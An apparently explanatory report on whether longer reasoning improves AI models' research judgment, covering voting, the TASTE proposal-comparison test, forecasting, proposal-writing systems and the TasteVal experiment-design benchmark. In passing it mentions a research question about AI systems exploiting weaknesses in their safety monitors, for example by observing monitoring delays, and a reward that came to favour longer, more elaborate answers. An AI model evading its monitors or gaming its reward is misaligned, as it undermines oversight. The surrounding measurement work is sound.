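Voting can make results much worse when a model has learned the wrong rule. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a test of how well models check altered mathematical solutions, voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76% to 32%. Voting helped more after the researchers trained a model for the task, which fits the idea that voting removes random error but not bias.

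### Where a long chain differs from a vote

A long chain of reasoning can change which way the model leans, unlike a set of independent votes. If a decisive objection comes up halfway through, the model may correctly answer a question it would usually get wrong. If longer reasoning did this for a quarter of the questions where the model leans the wrong way, the ceiling in the example would rise from 60% to 70%.

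Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets on difficult science questions. Accuracy rose, while the share of the error that was random fell only slightly in most models. This suggests that bias also shrank, since otherwise the random share would have fallen further. The researchers think this is probably because models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting mistakes.

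A long chain of reasoning can also do worse than a vote, because an early mistake can affect everything after it. Shen and Yao asked two models for an immediate answer, then had them answer again after full reasoning. Depending on the model and the test, 26–62% of the initial wrong answers stayed the same. The rest changed, sometimes to a different wrong answer.

Long chains sometimes also add random error. Hägele and colleagues compared a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Both were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were more random. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) studied two small models in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* and found that the most accurate of ten attempts at a mathematics problem tended to be among the shortest.

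The voting example also understates how well voting works on questions with many possible answers. Wrong answers tend to scatter, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Bay and Yearick's small model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but voting got 45% of the problems right. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), extra computation added 9.0 points on hard tasks where a single attempt succeeded only 8.4% of the time, whereas the two-option example would have predicted a loss. Voting doesn't apply when a model has to propose its own experiment, because two proposals will rarely match.

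### The case for transfer

Many habits that models learn from mathematics are useful elsewhere. A researcher who sees a small improvement should list other explanations for it, look for cases where the new method fails, and backtrack if one of the explanations fits. A model that has learned these habits on proofs might apply them to experiments.

The evidence for general habits is mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from errors 2.3–2.7 times as often as ordinary models on reasoning-heavy tests, but ordinary models recovered better on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. Boizard and colleagues' small models got worse at general open-ended tasks after reasoning training that covered only mathematics. Backtracking helps only if the model can tell when it has gone wrong, and the recognition argument gives reason to doubt that it can.

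A stronger reply is that many judgments contain parts a model can check. Suppose a proposal calls for testing five methods on four model sizes, with ten runs of each combination. At six hours per run, the 200 runs would take 1,200 hours of computing time, so a team with 300 hours couldn't carry out the plan. A literature search might show that somebody has already done the study, and a one-hour trial might show that the effect doesn't exist.

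Longer reasoning should help a model check the arithmetic in a research proposal. With tools, it should also help the model search for earlier work and run a trial, though some of that benefit would come from the new information the tools provide. These checks are good at ruling out bad proposals, but a team can't use them to determine which of several feasible, original projects is the most important.

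Success on open mathematical problems is further evidence of judgment. Buvanesh and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes. Nobody can try every approach to such a problem, so a system that solves one has to favour the promising approaches. Training on checkable problems may teach this skill, because a reward for the right answer reinforces all the choices that led to it, including the choice of approach.

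Bad choices are unusually easy to recover from in mathematics, though. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture could abandon a failed approach within its three-day run, while a team that picks the wrong six-month project may never find out that it chose badly. Judgment learned from mathematics therefore seems more likely to transfer to designing experiments, where results arrive within hours or days, than to choosing research problems.

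### What an effort comparison should show

The two sides expect different results when one model makes the same research judgments at several levels of effort:

| What to measure | If judgment gains little | If reasoning transfers well |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from low to max effort | They rise a little and then level off, while the model's programming scores keep rising | They keep rising over several effort levels |
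| Repeated answers to one question | They agree more with each other, but hardly more with the experts | They agree more with each other and with the experts |
| Questions the model usually gets wrong | It gets them wrong more consistently | It starts to get many of them right |
| Choices between proposals with no checkable flaws | Longer reasoning doesn't help | Longer reasoning still helps |

Repeated answers to the same question separate random error from bias. An experimenter could ask each question 20 times at each effort level. If the model becomes more consistent but no more accurate at higher effort, longer reasoning is reducing random error and leaving the bias in place.

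Flat scores alone would be weaker evidence, because the model may not have reasoned for longer. Kraishan set three token limits for GPT-5.1, from 1,024 to 8,192, but the model averaged 116–118 reasoning tokens at each.

The test might also be too small to detect a gain like the rise from 52% to 57% in the voting example. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 1,550 questions at each effort level if each level used different questions. Using the same questions at every level could reduce that number, but a test with only 100 or 200 questions could still easily miss the gain.

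## Does longer reasoning help models choose and propose research ideas?

Longer reasoning may help some models choose between research proposals, but the evidence is thin. In the most direct test so far, Claude Fable 5's agreement with AI safety researchers rose from chance level to modest as its reasoning effort increased, while other models showed no consistent gain. An agent that writes proposals finished more of them when it had a larger budget, though the finished ones weren't clearly better. Experts disagree so often about research ideas that the existing tests are too small to detect moderate improvements.

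### How TASTE tests the choice between proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE from proposals for short AI safety projects. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, whose projects last four months. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals. The team added some questions of its own and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut each set to three.

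One question was how to anticipate attacks from an AI system that deliberately targets weaknesses in the safeguards around it. One proposal in response was to measure whether such a system attacks more successfully when it can observe side effects of the monitoring software, such as delays.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 proposals. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, six alone and four in discussion.

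Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, the others shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was no higher overall (49%), but it was 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only those confident judgments, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 pairs and the same question in the other 18.

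The team estimated human agreement on these pairs at about 77% by comparing each label with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person behind the label. The estimate covers 85 pairs because the other seven produced ties. It also depends on which pairs the team dropped to enforce the limit of ten, and ranged from 70% to 82% when those pairs were chosen at random. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

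The 77% is a demanding standard for a model because it comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, on pairs that one of the two found easy to separate. A researcher reading the same proposals alone might well score lower, so a model at 60% isn't necessarily 17 points worse than an individual expert.

### Fable 5's gain at higher effort

In the main test, a model read two proposals along with the researchers' scoring guide and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first. Baig and colleagues averaged its answers over both orders of the proposals and versions with and without the motivating question. With each of the 19 models at its highest effort setting, Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 59%. Only Fable 5 did better than guessing could easily explain, and the margin was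 narrow.

The effort comparison in the main results covers Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at max. In a harder version of the test, models scored one proposal at a time from 1 to 5, and the team checked which proposal in each pair got the higher score. Fable 5's accuracy also rose in that version, from 46% to 58%. None of the other four models improved in both versions.

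If the gain is real, it matters, because at max effort Fable 5 covered more than a third of the distance between guessing (50%) and the human agreement rate (77%). It did so with fairly little reasoning. The five models' responses averaged between several hundred and several thousand tokens, and none had tools for looking up earlier work.

But 92 pairs is a small sample. If we treat the two effort levels as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

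$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{92}+\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{92}}\approx 0.073,$$

or 7.3 percentage points. A gain of 12 points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If effort made no difference, a model would still show a rise this large about 5% of the time.

Fable 5 was also the most successful of five models. If none of them benefited from effort, the chance that at least one would rise this much is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. The paper's appendix extends the comparison to 16 models, which raises that chance to 56%. These figures are rough because the models all judged the same pairs, so their results may not be independent.

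Comparing the two effort levels on the same pairs can be more sensitive than this calculation suggests, depending on how many choices changed. Fable 5 got about 11 more pairs right at max effort than at low. If its choice changed on 21 pairs, 16 for the better and 5 for the worse, the gain would be 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. If its choice changed on 45 pairs, 28 for the better and 17 for the worse, the gain would be back at 1.6.

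However, the pairs overlap. Four proposals appear ten times each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get many pairs wrong. Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing those four and found that Fable 5 still clearly improved with effort, reaching 62% on the remaining 52 pairs, which makes it less likely that a few unusual proposals caused the gain. The improvement in single-proposal scoring is also reassuring, but it uses the same labels, so it isn't an independent replication.

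### Instructions mattered as much as effort

In the main test, models predict someone else's opinion. Baig and colleagues also asked models which project they themselves thought was stronger, and reasoning effort generally helped less. Some of the benefit of longer reasoning may therefore come from working out what a safety researcher would like, which is a different skill from recognising good research.

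Other changes to the test moved scores about as much as effort did:

| Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Low to max effort, pairs | 48% | 60% |
| Fable 5 | Low to max effort, single proposals | 46% | 58% |
| Fable 5 | Adding the scoring guide | 46% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Asking for its own judgment instead of a prediction | 51% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | Adding examples of researchers' ratings to the scoring guide | 59% | 66% |

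Without the scoring guide, Fable 5 did no better than chance, even with longer reasoning. The guide explains what the Fellows Program is for, what separates a strong idea from a weak one, and which faults are easy to fix later.

The Opus 5 result is harder to interpret. A change in wording moved its score by 11 points, about as much as Fable 5's score varied across effort levels. Wording may matter that much, or swings of this size may be common on a test with 92 pairs. Either way, the ranking of models is not robust. Adding examples of past ratings to the guide didn't reliably help, and it lowered Opus 5's score from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

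### Biases that remained at max effort

Some models favoured a proposal because of its position. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of each pair, the least consistent model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, changed its probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the final scores average over both orders.

The order of the options in a pair had little effect on Fable 5's judgments. Its probabilities moved by about 4 points on average when the order changed, and by the same amount when it judged the same pair again. Taking a vote over many of its answers would therefore probably improve accuracy very little. Most of its remaining errors seem to be either mistakes it makes consistently or the result of unreliable labels.

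One consistent mistake models made was rewarding proposals for answering the motivating question. The scoring guide told researchers and models to treat all the proposals as adequate answers and judge their content. Models often ignored this instruction when both proposals answered the same question. In one automated analysis, 42% of their explanations for such pairs were based mainly on fit with the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs.

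On the 18 pairs with a shared question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Across the five main models, hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. The sample is tiny, but the pattern resembles the case in which a model is biased toward the wrong answer and more thought doesn't correct it. Fable 5 was reasoning at max effort and had been explicitly told to avoid the mistake. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, and seeing the questions seemed to help.

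Models also gave little weight to novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. Fable 5's novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the researchers' preferences but only 0.12 with its own preferences. Its importance ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with the researchers' preferences and 0.75 with its own. The other four models showed a similar pattern.

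So Fable 5 could partly recognise which ideas were new, but it mostly chose the project it considered more important, while the researchers preferred new ideas. This error may be easier to fix than ignorance, because a model that already has the relevant information might weigh it better with longer reasoning, or a developer might fix the problem with a clearer instruction.

### Larger budgets for forecasting a paper's reception

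Researchers can also score judgment against later events. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents records from before a cutoff date and asked them to forecast what happened afterwards. The agents could analyse the files but had no internet access. In one set of tasks, they predicted which of four new language-processing papers would receive the most citations, and in another, what level of award a paper would receive. Other tasks involved matching professors to their later work and forecasting scores on AI benchmarks.

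Ye and colleagues ran 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages. Most models became substantially more accurate as the limit rose. The Claude models gained the most, while the GPT models levelled off earlier. A higher message limit gives an agent more chances to search files and run calculations as well as to reason, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

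The benefit of using tools varied greatly between tasks. With a limit of 50 messages, agents correctly answered about two-thirds of the questions about professors, while models that answered directly got almost none right. But those questions mostly require finding the right publication record and comparing topics. Tools added about 10 points on citations but made little difference on average on awards, which depend most directly on experts' opinion of a paper's quality. Ye and colleagues also found that the gains from larger budgets were smaller or less reliable for awards than for professors and citations.

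Accuracy on awards remained low. The best model scored 33.6% on new papers, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible levels. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got none right, which is hard to explain by poor judgment alone.

Some of the gain from a larger budget probably came from more runs finishing the task. Of the 1,759 runs that Ye and colleagues analysed, 28.7% hit the message limit before giving an answer, 35.8% ended with a correct answer, and 35.5% ended with a wrong one. Agents that finished were right about half the time. If every unfinished run had continued and done equally well, overall accuracy would have risen from 36% to 50% without any improvement in judgment.

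Citations and awards are also imperfect measures of good research. Ye and colleagues counted citations in November 2025 for papers published earlier that year, so a paper whose value took longer to emerge would look like a failure. Well-known authors and fashionable topics also attract citations. A model could learn to predict well which papers will get attention and still give poor advice about which project to start.

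### Writing proposals with a larger budget

Proposing an idea differs from choosing between two finished ones because the model has to come up with the options itself. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with several specialised agents. One looks for a weakness shared by existing methods, another searches other fields for a mechanism that might address it, and a third turns the result into a full proposal. The system starts from a problem that human researchers tackled in a 2026 paper, but it can only search literature from before 2026.

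The researchers tested the effect of a larger budget on 40 of these problems. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, and changed only the number of turns each agent could take, keeping the number of tokens per turn the same.

| Turn budget | Average reward | Completed proposals | Turns used by the coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.290 | 60% | 34 |
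| High | 0.465 | 100% | 55 |

The reward rose by 60%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that more computation raises quality. But the rise in completed proposals could account for the whole increase. If runs that fail the validity checks score zero, as Liu and colleagues describe, the low-budget proposals that passed averaged about 0.48 (0.290 ÷ 0.60), and the high-budget proposals averaged about 0.47. The larger budget would then have produced more completed proposals of about the same quality.

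The calculation is less certain than it looks, because the paper's definition of the reward allows a failed run to earn something:

$$r=0.85\,g\left(\frac{r_{\text{free}}+r_{\text{ref}}+r_{\text{cit}}}{3}\right)+0.15\,r_{\text{proc}}.$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the proposal passes the validity checks and 0 otherwise. The first term in brackets is a quality rating that Qwen3.6-27B, the same model that wrote the proposals, gives with its reasoning switched off. The other two measure the proposal's similarity to what the human researchers did and the overlap between its citations and theirs. The last term, $r_{\text{proc}}$, rewards the agent for following procedural rules.

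If every failed run had received the full 0.15 for following the rules, the completed low-budget proposals would have averaged only 0.38, which would mean that quality improved with the larger budget. But failed runs probably received less than 0.15, because missing sections and invalid formats lower the procedural score.

The problems may also have differed in difficulty. The system completed about 24 proposals with the low budget, perhaps on the easier problems, and all 40 with the high budget. If the full set was harder on average, an equal average score would mean that quality had improved. Comparing the same 24 problems at both budgets would help show whether the high budget led to better proposals or only to more completed ones.

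When the budget was fixed, runs that used more turns or tokens didn't get higher rewards. Liu and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which can take more turns and still end in lower scores, so the result doesn't show that the extra work was useless. But the reward favours proposals that resemble a published paper, so even a clear gain wouldn't show whether the ideas were more worthwhile.

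### Models compared with human researchers

Larger studies compare models' ideas with people's but don't vary how long the models reason. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. The models could search papers published by the end of 2025. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers people published between January and August 2026.

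Zhong and colleagues compared ideas by breaking each paper and proposal into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. A separate model checked which parts matched, and rare matches counted for more. The researchers also measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another, which gave a human baseline. On average, the proposals reached only 18% of that baseline for ideas and 26% for cited literature.

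Writing many more proposals didn't close the gap. The main experiments used sets of 300 proposals. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets by a factor of 3.8 to 17, to equal the number of human papers, the match improved slowly and levelled off well below the human level. This experiment tested more attempts, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning about each proposal would help.

The models often worked on the same broad tasks as people and used similar methods, but they combined tasks and methods differently. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly to turn a recognised problem into a concrete approach. Judging by the figures, models also seem to struggle to identify specific problems. In machine learning systems, for example, other human papers matched the problem in 28% of the 2026 papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched the problem in only 1%, even in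 the setting that gave models the most help from their peers' proposals.

A low match doesn't necessarily mean that an idea is bad. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. Matching the literature and proposing good research are evidently different things, which is why the expert reviews are more informative. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told where they came from:

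| Rating (out of 100) | Human papers | Models' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The largest gap was in expected success, and it was wider for proposals that didn't match any human paper. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the unusual proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked. But the comparison favours the human papers, whose authors had already run experiments and could drop approaches that failed. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the models' proposals came from AI, compared with 39% of the papers, so bias against AI-written work could have affected the ratings.

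The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 46.9 on the overall rating, close to the human papers. It beat them on soundness, presentation and contribution but trailed by 9 points on expected success. Reviewers can apparently rate a fluent, well-argued proposal highly while doubting that the project would work.

Baig and colleagues saw a similar mixture of promising and weak ideas when they generated proposals for TASTE. Of the researchers' scores, 14% were 4 or 5, which correspond to a research fellow on a good day or a full-time researcher, and 49% were 1 or 2. Opus 4.6 had written 80 proposals for each question, and automatic selection had removed most of them before the researchers scored the rest. Many poor ideas therefore remained even after many attempts and filtering by a model's own judgment.

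The team also ran a small blind trial in December 2025. A system based on a language model wrote 40 proposals, and the team entered two of them in a real selection round for the Fellows Program without telling the judges that a model had written them. Nobody noticed. One proposal came last and the other came 37th out of 74. The better result shows that a model can produce an average proposal by the standards of professional researchers, but people had picked that proposal from the 40.

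### How disagreement limits the measurements

Disagreement among experts makes improvements harder to see. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every expert independently identifies it with probability $q$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A=q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If experts agree 77% of the time, each of them is right about 87% of the time, so a model that always picked the better proposal would score about 87% against one expert's labels. The 77% agreement rate is the right benchmark for judging whether a model does as well as an expert, but a model can score higher.

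Wrong labels also shrink the effect of longer reasoning. A model that picks the better proposal with probability $a$ matches an expert's label with probability $aq+(1-a)(1-q)$. Raising $a$ by 10 points therefore raises the model's score by only $10\sqrt{2A-1}$ points. The table applies this to the agreement rates that Baig and colleagues found with different ways of choosing pairs:

| Human agreement rate | Highest possible score | Measured gain from a true gain of 10 points | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels |
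|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 2.4 points | 17 times as many |
| 68% | 80% | 6.0 points | 2.8 times as many |
| 77% | 87% | 7.3 points | 1.9 times as many |
| 83% | 91% | 8.1 points | 1.5 times as many |

With the researchers' first, unfiltered judgments, even a large improvement in a model would have been almost impossible to detect. If Fable 5's 12-point gain on TASTE's final labels wasn't luck, it would correspond to a true gain of about 16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter using different pairs at each effort level would need about 270 pairs per level. TASTE has about a third of that number.

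Filtering improves the labels but leaves less data. Among confident judgments on proposals for the same question, requiring a gap of at least two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% but reduced the number of pairs from 58 to 18. It also removed the close calls. A test made of clear cases provides less evidence about the choice a research manager faces after rejecting the obviously weak proposals.

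The mathematics assumes that experts differ only because some of them make mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a model to classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
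| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| The proposal was confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Longer reasoning could plausibly prevent errors caused by misreading, and a literature search could fill gaps in knowledge. Disagreements about what would work are harder to resolve, because someone may have to run the experiment. When researchers weigh importance and novelty differently, there may be no single right answer for a model to find, however long it reasons.

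For that last group, a label records one person's priorities. This matters for TASTE because a single researcher supplied 38 of its 92 labels. A model could pass the test because it shares that researcher's priorities, or fail because its own are different but reasonable. Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with the label and 56% on the 16 where most disagreed. We would expect a higher score on the first set if Fable 5 were picking up a shared standard, but 16 pairs are too few to establish the difference.

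*TIGER* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats taste as one researcher's preferences. Two PhD researchers and three simulated ones each rated 2,000 ideas, and a separate model learned each rater's preferences. This avoids the need for a consensus and suits a tool that helps one scientist, but it can't show whether that scientist's preferences lead to good research.

Disagreement also affects tests that use models as judges. Liu and colleagues asked two experts to rate 50 proposals and found a correlation of 0.56 between their ratings. The three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which Liu and colleagues consider comparable. But an average of two ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to match. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two at 0.56, that expert's correlation with their average would be

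$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{(1+0.56)/2}}\approx 0.63.$$

The model judges were therefore probably somewhat worse than another expert. If a project used one of them to measure the benefit of longer reasoning, the judge's errors would affect the result as well as the experts' disagreement. Longer reasoning could also produce more elaborate proposals that the judge rates higher even though the research is no better. Liu and colleagues had this problem during training, when one version of their reward increasingly favoured longer and more elaborate answers.

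## Does longer reasoning help models design experiments?

Longer reasoning probably helps models design experiments, at least when every experiment ends in a quick and reliable score. In the main comparison of effort levels, Claude Opus 5 used computing time about twice as efficiently at max effort as at low effort. It seemed to do better still when it had to keep thinking between experiments. But the comparison covers one model and at most eight tasks, so the estimates are imprecise. Hiding the score roughly halved models' efficiency, and the researchers didn't compare effort levels with the score hidden.

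### Separating design from programming

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal around eight AI research problems they wrote themselves. They keep the details private because a model that had seen solutions in training could score well without designing anything. The problems include choosing training text, training language models, predicting people's preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. The best achievable score on each problem is far better than what experts reach, so TasteVal can also measure models that outperform people.

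In a published example that isn't part of the test, the researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text four or five times. A good researcher has to work out whether that much repetition helps, how strictly to filter out spam and menus, and how much of the budget to use to answer these questions.

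TasteVal gives design and programming to different agents so that bugs don't hide good ideas. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Opus 4.8 at high effort, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed instead of guessing. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that are too vague or that contain code, and another rejects reports that contain research advice. Any gain a Researcher makes at higher effort therefore can't come from better programming.

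Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 120 hours of elapsed time. Time when the chip is idle doesn't count toward the 40 hours, so the Researcher can reason at length without using them up. After each submission, it receives a score on a validation set. Its final result comes from a separate test set, whose scores it never sees.

The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is demanding because each model's result is an average over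 several runs.

### Calculating the compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the expert's computing time divided by the model's, and it has to be measured at a score both reached. Suppose a naive solution to a task scores 0, and the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores, here the expert's 1, so the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

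The calculation also works when the model is weaker. If the model finishes at 0.8 and the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. In general, let $s$ be the lower final score, and let $T_E(s)$ and $T_M(s)$ be the computing time that the expert and the model needed to reach it. The multiplier is

$$m=\frac{T_E(s)}{T_M(s)},$$

where the researcher with the lower final score counts as having used the full 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers with a geometric mean, first over a model's runs on each task and then over tasks. With this kind of average, a multiplier of 4 and a multiplier of ¼ cancel out to 1.

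Longer runs give a researcher more chances to learn from one result before planning the next experiment, whereas more chips only allow more experiments at once. So a multiplier of 2 doesn't mean that the researcher could manage with half as many chips over the same period.

Once a model passes the expert's best score, further improvement doesn't change its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with the best of Opus 5's runs at max effort, then convert the result into expert units. Because all versions of Opus 5 go through the same conversion, the estimated benefit of effort on a given set of tasks doesn't depend on how good the human experts were.

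Separating the two jobs could hurt a model's performance, since a designer who never sees the code may misunderstand what happened. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only designed, a difference well within the margin of error. The combined agent trained about three times as many models but scored its work about half as often.

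### Opus 5 at four levels of reasoning

Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5 as the Researcher at low, medium and max effort. They also built a scaffold called Super-Think, in which Opus 5 reasons at max effort. After starting an experiment, the model has to keep working until it has written 200,000 tokens or the experiment has finished.

| Version of Opus 5 | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, expert = 1 (95% interval) | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
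|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 (0.39–0.93) | 0.92 (0.72–1.16) | 18.9 | 0.27 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 (0.58–1.81) | 1.07 (0.87–1.36) | 25.1 | 0.35 |
| Max effort | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Super-Think | 2.11 (1.47–2.96) | 1.29 (1.08–1.61) | 22.9 | 3.40 |

At low effort, Opus 5 used computing time less efficiently than the best expert. At medium effort, it was about as efficient as the expert, and at max effort, its estimated efficiency multiplier was 2.2 times its value at low effort.

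Extra experiments don't explain Opus 5's gain from medium to max effort. The model had the same 40 hours of computing at every effort level, and it proposed slightly fewer experiments at max than at medium. From low to medium, the number of experiments rose by a third, so extra experiments could explain any gain there.

The overlap between the intervals for low and max effort is weaker evidence against a real difference than it may seem, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and a task that suits Opus 5 at one effort level probably suits it at the others. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the errors are highly correlated across models. On the six tasks they used to compare all four versions, the multiplier rose with the number of tokens the Researcher wrote. If effort made no difference, four results would fall in that order only one time in 24. We can be fairly confident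 that Opus 5 benefited from longer reasoning, but much less confident about how much it gained from any single increase in effort.

#### The gain from forced thinking

Judging by the averages per run, the table's Super-Think row covers seven tasks and the other rows cover eight. The ratio of 2.11 to 1.29, about 1.64, is therefore a misleading measure of how much Super-Think improved Opus 5's efficiency.

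A single task can change the mean considerably, since multipliers for different tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more. If a model has a multiplier of 1.6 on seven tasks and 0.16 on the eighth, its geometric mean over all eight is 1.2. Leaving out the eighth task raises the mean to 1.6, although the model is no better at designing experiments.

On the six shared tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Super-Think was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary max effort, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 2.18. The best estimate is a useful gain, but the data are also consistent with a small loss or a doubling. The average cost of a run rose by 53%.

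It is unclear how quickly the benefit tapers off, and *Research is exploration*, a forum comment on automating research, lists this as an open question. Opus 5's multiplier rose by 67% from low to medium effort and by 33% from medium to max, then by 38% with Super-Think on the shared tasks. These steps involve different amounts of reasoning, so the percentages don't measure the gain per token. Super-Think increased the cost by a larger percentage than it increased the multiplier.

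#### Small changes in final scores

Final scores changed much less than the multipliers. The average final score rose about 21% from low to max effort, from 0.92 to 1.11 on a scale where the expert scores 1. Super-Think raised the score only slightly further on the shared tasks.

Both results can be right because progress on these problems tends to slow down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to reach 1. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 0.9 then has a multiplier of 0.5, although its score after 40 hours is only 10% lower than the expert's. A team short of computing time would care about the multiplier. If the team only wanted the best result it could get in 40 hours, the benefit of longer reasoning would look modest.

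#### Spending the money in other ways

At these prices, the computing time saved by longer thinking roughly offsets its extra cost. Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newer model, cost an average of $282 per run, and Super-Think cost 42% more, or about $400. Ordinary max effort with Opus 5 then comes to about $260. If Super-Think really is 1.38 times as efficient, it would reach the same score in 29 hours instead of 40. Stopping then would cut its cost to about $290, 11% more than the ordinary Opus 5 run.

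Chip time accounts for only $100 of a full run's cost. If each experiment used two such chips instead of one, with the same gain in efficiency, the two methods would cost about the same. With more than two, the longer thinking would be cheaper. This calculation is rough and relies on the uncertain figure of 1.38. Even at $400, a run costs less than a twentieth of the $9,123 average for a human expert.

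A team could also pay for a second run and keep the better of the two. Jaffe and Sherburn examined this approach for up to three runs, choosing the one with the best validation score and counting the cost of them all. A second run doubles the cost and uses another 40 hours of computing. If the logarithms of the multipliers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the better of two runs beats the average by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on that scale. To match a gain of 1.38, the multipliers of individual runs would typically have to differ from the average by a factor of about 1.8. Picking the better run is also easy only because TasteVal provides a score for comparing them.

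Another option is to use a newer model. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, and only the Super-Think version of Opus 5 had one too close to tell apart. Across the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, raising Opus 5 from low to max effort improves the multiplier as much as three and a half months of model progress, and Super-Think adds another month and a half.

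More effort can also make up for an older model, depending on how much effort the newer model uses. Opus 4.8 at max effort had a lower estimated multiplier (0.84) than Opus 5 at medium effort (0.97), but a higher one than Opus 5 at low effort (0.58). A company that upgrades its model but lowers the effort to save money could therefore get worse experiments than before.

### How Opus 5 used the extra thinking

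Jaffe and Sherburn read the transcripts to see what changed under Super-Think. Opus 5 often wrote down numerical predictions before it saw a result. It also listed conditions for stopping an experiment early and searched the literature much more widely.

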